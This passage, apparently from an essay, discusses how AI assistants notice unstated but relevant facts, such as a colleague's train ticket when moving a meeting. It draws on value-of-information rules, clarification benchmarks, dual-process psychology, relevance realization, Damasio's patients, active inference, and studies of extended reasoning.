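Moving the meeting would lose $200 because of the colleague's ticket. Suppose a question costs the user the equivalent of $3. If there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has a ticket like this, the expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = $10, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2, so it should move the meeting without asking. The break-even chance is 3 / 200, or 1.5 per cent.

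This is a simple case of a rule from decision theory that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied to assistants in *Value of Information*. Their program estimates how well the best available action would turn out on average, given its current information. It then estimates how well the best action would turn out after each possible answer to a question, and averages these estimates according to how likely the answers are. The value of the question is the second average minus the first, and the program asks the question if that value exceeds the burden of asking. In the ticket example, moving the meeting without asking loses *pL* on average, compared with the best choice in each case. Asking avoids that loss, so the question is worth *pL*.

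Dong and colleagues tried the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the rule did at least as well as the best alternative, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task. But the tasks specified from the start what the program had to find out. The guessing game came with a list of 100 animals, and the diagnosis task with a list of 15 diseases.

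Nobody gives an assistant a list of what could go wrong with a client meeting. To judge whether the chance of a wasted ticket is 5 per cent or 1 per cent, it has to think of tickets, and then of the facts that bear on the estimate, such as that the colleague lives in another city and the meeting isn't a video call. Estimating *p* therefore raises the relevance problem again. As with McCarthy's sea monster, nobody can assign the wasted ticket a probability before thinking of it. An assistant that never considers travel in effect sets *p* to zero, and under the rule it then acts however large the loss would be.

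A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" would avoid this difficulty if users reliably answered it well, but the user in this example may have forgotten about the ticket too. Asking whether anyone has booked travel for Wednesday is more likely to remind them, but the assistant has to think of travel before it can ask.

### Facts that matter and facts that only sound as if they do

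Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether models ask about the right things. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which some of the facts are known only to a simulated colleague. The colleague answers questions about specific people or things but not general ones. In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles but isn't told that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Both deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan.

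To decide which facts matter, Tang and colleagues imagined a planner who doesn't know whether a fact *h* is true. They scored each plan *x* from 0 for the best possible to 1 for one that can't work, and defined the value of knowing *h* as

Δ = min<sub>x</sub> max(loss of *x* if *h* is false, loss of *x* if *h* is true)

The planner chooses the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and Δ is the loss in that outcome. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the planner gains nothing by asking. Unlike the rule about *pL*, this measure doesn't require a probability.

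The four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 per cent of the tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. So most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the matching facts that didn't. On most of the larger tasks, even this small preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

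The value of a fact also depends on what else the planner knows. The return time of vehicle 1 has a value of 0.353 to a planner who knows none of the other hidden facts, but only 0.007 to one who knows them all. The value of a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. This dependence is a precise version of Dreyfus's first premise, that facts matter only in a context. Because of it, a model can't rank the possible questions once and work down the list.

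Asking helps when the model can tell that something is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that models could already do. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task within three attempts. With two details missing, it solved 38.7 per cent, or 80.6 per cent when it could ask a simulated user. In some cases a vague phrase such as "the file" did more harm than leaving the detail out, because models confidently guessed what it meant. A missing detail is harder to notice in the request to move the client meeting, because the request looks complete.

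Assistants may need to ask only a few questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions in simulated customer service. The models kept 86 to 94 per cent of their score with unlimited questions, and the burden on users fell by 36 to 73 per cent. The researchers measured burden by counting questions and adding a penalty for unnecessary or hard-to-read ones.

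They also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' rule, in which the model estimated how much it would learn from each question. Compared with no limit, this version had a slightly lower task score and a slightly higher burden, and a separate model judged its questions less useful. It differed from the original rule, but the result fits the suspicion that the estimates are the weak part, since the formula is easy to apply once a model has good estimates.

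Training may improve those judgements. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with only written instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with two rewards, one based on whether the user's reply made the correct answer more probable and the other on whether the request had been ambiguous. An assistant could learn this way to ask about travel before it moves a meeting, if its training included enough meetings for which somebody had already bought a ticket.

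## Whether robust assistance needs intuition

A good secretary, asked to move the client meeting, might think of the colleague's train ticket at once, without going through a list of possible problems or estimating *p* × *L*. Most people would call this intuition. The claim that an assistant needs intuition too can mean three things:

- *Recognition:* it must see quickly, from experience, what matters in a situation, without working through reasons.
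- *A warning feeling:* it must have a felt sense that something is wrong, which makes it hesitate before it knows why.
- *Care:* it must mind how things turn out, which on this view takes a body and needs of its own.

The secretary may have all three, but they don't always occur together. For example, a chess program can recognize a strong position without caring whether it wins, and a devoted parent can overlook what matters most.

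### Recognition in trained networks

If Herbert Simon was right that intuition is recognition, trained networks may already have it. Case and Danger take this view of intuition in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They compare neural networks "very loosely" to intuition and hand-written symbolic programs to logic. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise classifies a model that answers directly as thinking fast.

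The best evidence comes from chess. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on 10 million games, using a conventional chess program's evaluations of the positions. Unlike Deep Blue, the network chose its moves without searching ahead, which is close to how Dreyfus thought masters play. It reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people.

Recognition can still be wrong, as when a model recommends walking to the car wash because it is nearby. In 2009, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of firefighters, tried to settle when to trust an expert's quick judgement. They agreed that the situation must be regular enough to learn from and that the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but office work often fails the second, because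 an assistant that moves a meeting may never learn that somebody's ticket went to waste.

Case and Danger don't think pattern-matching is enough either. They combined their symbolic program with the previous year's best neural system for a set of visual puzzles, and the combined system did better than each did alone.

### Checking the first answer

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1, for quick and effortless judgement, and System 2, for slow and deliberate thought. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The wrong answer feels as right as a correct one, which is the best argument for letting deliberate checking override intuition.

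Language models can make the same mistake. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-3 often answered 10 cents too. It adds that models don't shift to slower thinking by themselves the way people do when a situation demands it, and that developers can set how much models reason. A little reasoning may help a lot. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found that about 30 tokens of reasoning restored the robustness of models built for fast decisions.

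The bat-and-ball problem mentions both items in the question, so anyone who decides to check their answer knows what to check. But an assistant checking its plan to move a client meeting has to think of travel first, which takes recognition.

The division into two systems is also disputed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the objection of psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that both kinds of judgement follow rules, which differ only in how complex they are and how easily they come to mind. If they are right, giving a model more time doesn't guarantee that it will think differently.

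### Help that doesn't depend on judgement

An elevator takes people to the right floor without knowing why they want to go there. It is reliable because it can do very few things and the passengers choose among them. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since the 1980s that software should leave people in control by showing them what it is doing and letting them reverse it. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding assistants follows much the same principle.

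This approach has a good record. The program that checked the Space Shuttle's manoeuvres needed no intuition, because engineers had described every switch and valve that could matter. Similarly, if an office's travel system recorded which meeting each ticket was for, a simple rule would find the colleague's ticket every time.

Without such a record, asking for confirmation leaves the judgement to the user. A message such as "Move the meeting to Friday and notify five guests?" gives a user who has forgotten the ticket no reason to refuse. Restrictions and confirmation therefore work best where somebody has already identified what can go wrong, or where the user will notice it. Elsewhere they can limit the damage, but the assistant will still miss problems.

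### Bacteria and large worlds

A much stronger claim comes from work on *relevance realization*, a name that the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues gave in 2012 to the ability to find what matters. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a paper that Vervaeke co-wrote, argue that every living thing has this ability, including bacteria, and that no algorithm does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

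1. An organism lives in a "large world", where nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already fixed what counts as a feature, an action or a goal.
2. Shortcuts can make a problem manageable. But to use one, the organism must already have a definite goal and be able to tell which earlier situations the present one resembles, and this takes a judgement of relevance.
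3. If that judgement were another search, it would need limits of its own, and so would the search for those limits, without end.
4. Organisms find what is relevant anyway, so they can't be doing it purely by algorithm.

In their view, organisms manage it because they have something to lose. A cell constantly makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, and dies if it stops. So some things are good or bad for the cell itself, whereas a machine's purposes come from outside. What matters also depends on the creature. Water is like syrup to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill through it, but the stickiness hardly affects a porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead.

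In Vervaeke's account, minds work out what is relevant through opposed tendencies, such as concentrating and looking around, or exploring and sticking with what works, which compete for the organism's resources. The balance keeps shifting as the organism finds out what helps, without a rule for relevance. The account is plausible, and it explains why no fixed list of relevant features would be enough.

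The argument against machines is weaker. Step 3 is close to Dreyfus's regress, which can end in a trained process that doesn't consult a rule. Jaeger and colleagues reply that somebody still has to set up the training and give it a target. They are right, but an assistant is supposed to get its goals from someone else. The ticket matters because it costs the user's colleague $200. An assistant that had to keep itself alive would have its own needs competing for its attention.

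*Naturalizing relevance realization* also compares its conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Even if nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance, a program might still find what is relevant well enough to be useful, just as programs recognize faces although nobody has a complete theory of what makes a face recognizable. An online review of the paper objects that the argument relies on a classical notion of computation and ignores less conventional ways of processing information.

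### Damasio's patients

If caring about outcomes helps people to judge, those who lose some of their emotional responses should judge worse. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described such patients in *Descartes' Error* (1994), who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the lower front of the brain. Their intelligence and memory were largely intact, but they made disastrous decisions about work, money and other people.

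One of Damasio's patients had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour he went through his other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might affect the choice. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once. He resembled Dennett's robot R1D1, which was still working out the effects of its plan when the bomb went off.

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a choice turns out badly, the brain associates that kind of choice with the bodily state that followed, such as a tense stomach. If a similar option comes up later, the brain brings back some of that state, or imitates it without involving the rest of the body. The bad feeling marks the option before reasoning starts, so the person drops it and thinks only about the few that remain.

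Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with a gambling task. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but have such heavy penalties that a player loses $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but a player gains $250 over ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while the patients kept returning to the $100 decks. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a $100 deck, apparently before they could say that the deck was bad.

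Later experiments raised doubts about nearly every part of this interpretation:

- Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail, and found that those who chose well usually knew already which decks were better.
- Ingrid Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players now sweated more before choosing from the *good* decks, so the sweating may reflect the size of the stakes.
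- Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, which players must learn to disregard. When the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people.
- H. C. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people with a disease that prevents most of these bodily changes, and they did well on the task.

Damasio can answer the last result by saying that the brain imitated the missing bodily states. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The patients' difficulties in everyday life are well documented, but it is much less certain that bodily signals explain them.

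Even if Damasio is right, a quick signal, learned from bad outcomes, helps his healthy players by removing an option or making them pause. Minsky's censors were meant to do the same job, which doesn't seem to require a feeling. An assistant that had learned to pause before moving any meeting with an out-of-town guest would benefit from that pause whether or not it felt uneasy.

### Acting to avoid surprise

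Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes such weighing of options mathematically. In this theory, a creature constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the creature can revise its beliefs or act to make the prediction true. For example, an animal that expects to be warm but finds itself cold can move into the sun. The theory thus treats preferences as expectations, and the creature acts to reduce expected surprise. The less probable an observation was, the more surprising it is.

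To choose a plan, the creature compares a quantity called expected free energy. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, try to derive its several formulations from a single starting point. In one formulation, the score of a plan *π* is

G(π) = −(information gain + pragmatic value)

and the best plan has the lowest score. Information gain is how much the creature expects to learn, and pragmatic value is how well the expected results match its preferences.

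Suppose an assistant believes there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has a ticket for Wednesday, and that searching the mail would settle the matter. The expected information gain is the uncertainty the search would remove:

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

If the chance were 1 per cent, the gain would be only about 0.06. The assistant should search if the gain exceeds the pragmatic value lost by searching.

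Supporters claim that the theory also explains relevance. On their account, a creature gives more weight to signals it expects to be reliable and favours actions that quickly reduce its errors. This resembles Sperber and Wilson's suggestion that a line of thought gets more effort while it keeps producing results.

*What active inference still can't do*, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in October 2025, rejects the claim. It examines a recent account of this kind and earlier attempts, and concludes that none of them adequately explains how people identify what is relevant, even in situations that seem new to them. It adds that no other theory in cognitive science has done so either.

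The ticket example supports this conclusion because the formula, like the rule for when to ask, can't help an assistant that never thinks of tickets. A model trained on enough text might include tickets and thousands of other possibilities, but then the training would have solved most of the problem before the formula was applied.

Jaeger and colleagues make the related objection that a creature can weigh signals in this way only if it already has goals. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, defends the theory against other criticisms but still calls it "doomed" as a general theory of agency because it can't yet handle how inference and decisions depend on context.

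### The same model with more time to think

If slow thinking corrects quick judgement, a model should find more unstated conditions when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning helps with problems that have several steps. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 points on reading comprehension. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy improved by 21.3 per cent on short factual questions and by 50.3 per cent on questions that require combining facts. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length did better on tasks that need extended reasoning, but not on pattern-matching.

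Two studies from early 2026 made the comparison for unstated conditions. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple but has requirements that the user doesn't mention, and the model passes only if it meets them all. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave models 100 brainteasers, many of them similar to the car wash question.

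| Model | Test | Standard setting | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | iPhone tasks | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | iPhone tasks | 33.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | iPhone tasks | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | iPhone tasks | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | iPhone tasks | 28.3% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | iPhone tasks | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Brainteasers | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Brainteasers | 77.3% | 80.3% |

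On the iPhone tasks, every change is well within the margin of error, which is between six and seven points for each score. The standard setting already had models give a reason for each action, so this compares some reasoning with more reasoning. Still, the result counts against the idea that longer deliberation is enough. Li and colleagues also found that telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by no more than 0.013, which counts against the same idea.

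Extended reasoning also produced only small gains on the brainteasers. Asking the questions in Chinese raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6 points, twice as much as extended reasoning did. Tang also reports that reasoning made models worse at some kinds of question, and suggests that it led them to replace correct first answers with wrong ones. But each kind has only five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs per question, the totals imply three. The largest fall, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, therefore amounts to four answers out of 15. On questions like the car wash one, reasoning gained GPT-5.4 two correct answers and lost Claude one.

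*HalluWorld* (2026) has better evidence that thinking can increase errors. It tests models on a described world, with some questions about what is there and others about what would follow from an event. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent on the first kind but rose from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible steps. This matters for assistants because the harder part of moving a meeting is foreseeing what follows from it.

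Recognition did fairly well in these comparisons, since most of the brainteasers the models solved were also solved at the standard setting. But it also caused many of the mistakes, including the open models' immediate preference for walking to the car wash. Jo's four short steps suggest that what a model writes down can matter more than how much it writes.

### Looking before acting

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined what successful models did differently. In one task, a user asked for help with captions during a lecture. Most models turned on captions on the iPhone, but the sound was going to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the sound was going and turned on captions there. In tasks of this type, eight models skipped that check 73 per cent of the time. Successful models also tended to confirm that a change had worked, and chose the tool with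 the narrowest effect, such as a magnifier for one document instead of larger text everywhere.

These results favour checking, if checking means getting new information. A model can't learn about the Apple TV just by thinking longer about captions. The results also support the case for restricted environments. Each simulated iPhone had only three to five apps or settings, with two to four actions each, so a model could have run every harmless check without any sense of which one mattered. A real mailbox allows too many checks to run them all, so the assistant needs recognition to choose among them.

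The scores are weak evidence of how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and another passed. The models also couldn't ask the user anything, so the tasks couldn't test the effect of asking for confirmation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* provides better evidence on that, finding that an instruction to stop and ask made unauthorized changes much rarer but left more tasks unfinished.

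None of these tests provides evidence about whether an assistant needs to care. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can imitate parts of relevance realization, so they could count any success as imitation and any failure as confirmation. To make their view testable, they would have to name a task that they predict no algorithm will ever do well. Damasio's hypothesis makes predictions only about people. Active inference can describe almost any behaviour after the fact if the modeller can choose the creature's preferences freely, so only particular models based on it can be tested.

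### How often people get it wrong

Tang describes the brainteasers as trivially easy for people but didn't test them on anyone. That is risky because some of the questions are less clear than they look. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. The expected answer is to sail, but the right answer surely depends on what is wrong with the boat.

In Wunderlich's report, more than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question chose to walk. Some were probably careless, but people who give instructions to assistants are careless too. The trained annotators in Li and colleagues' study did much better, choosing the cautious action in 96.5 per cent of judgements when a hidden constraint applied.

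An assistant can reasonably be called competent even if it sometimes misses a hidden constraint. But scoring as well as people on a questionnaire doesn't make it as safe as a person. Someone who walks to a car wash and leaves the car at home will notice the mistake within a minute, whereas an assistant may finish the job and report success. A popular model can also make the same mistake for millions of users, while people's mistakes vary.

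An assistant as good as the annotators would still miss the hidden constraint in about 35 of every 1,000 requests that had one. That error rate may be acceptable for calendar entries, which someone can move back, but it is far too high for deleting files or sending money, even if the assistant's intuition is good by human standards.
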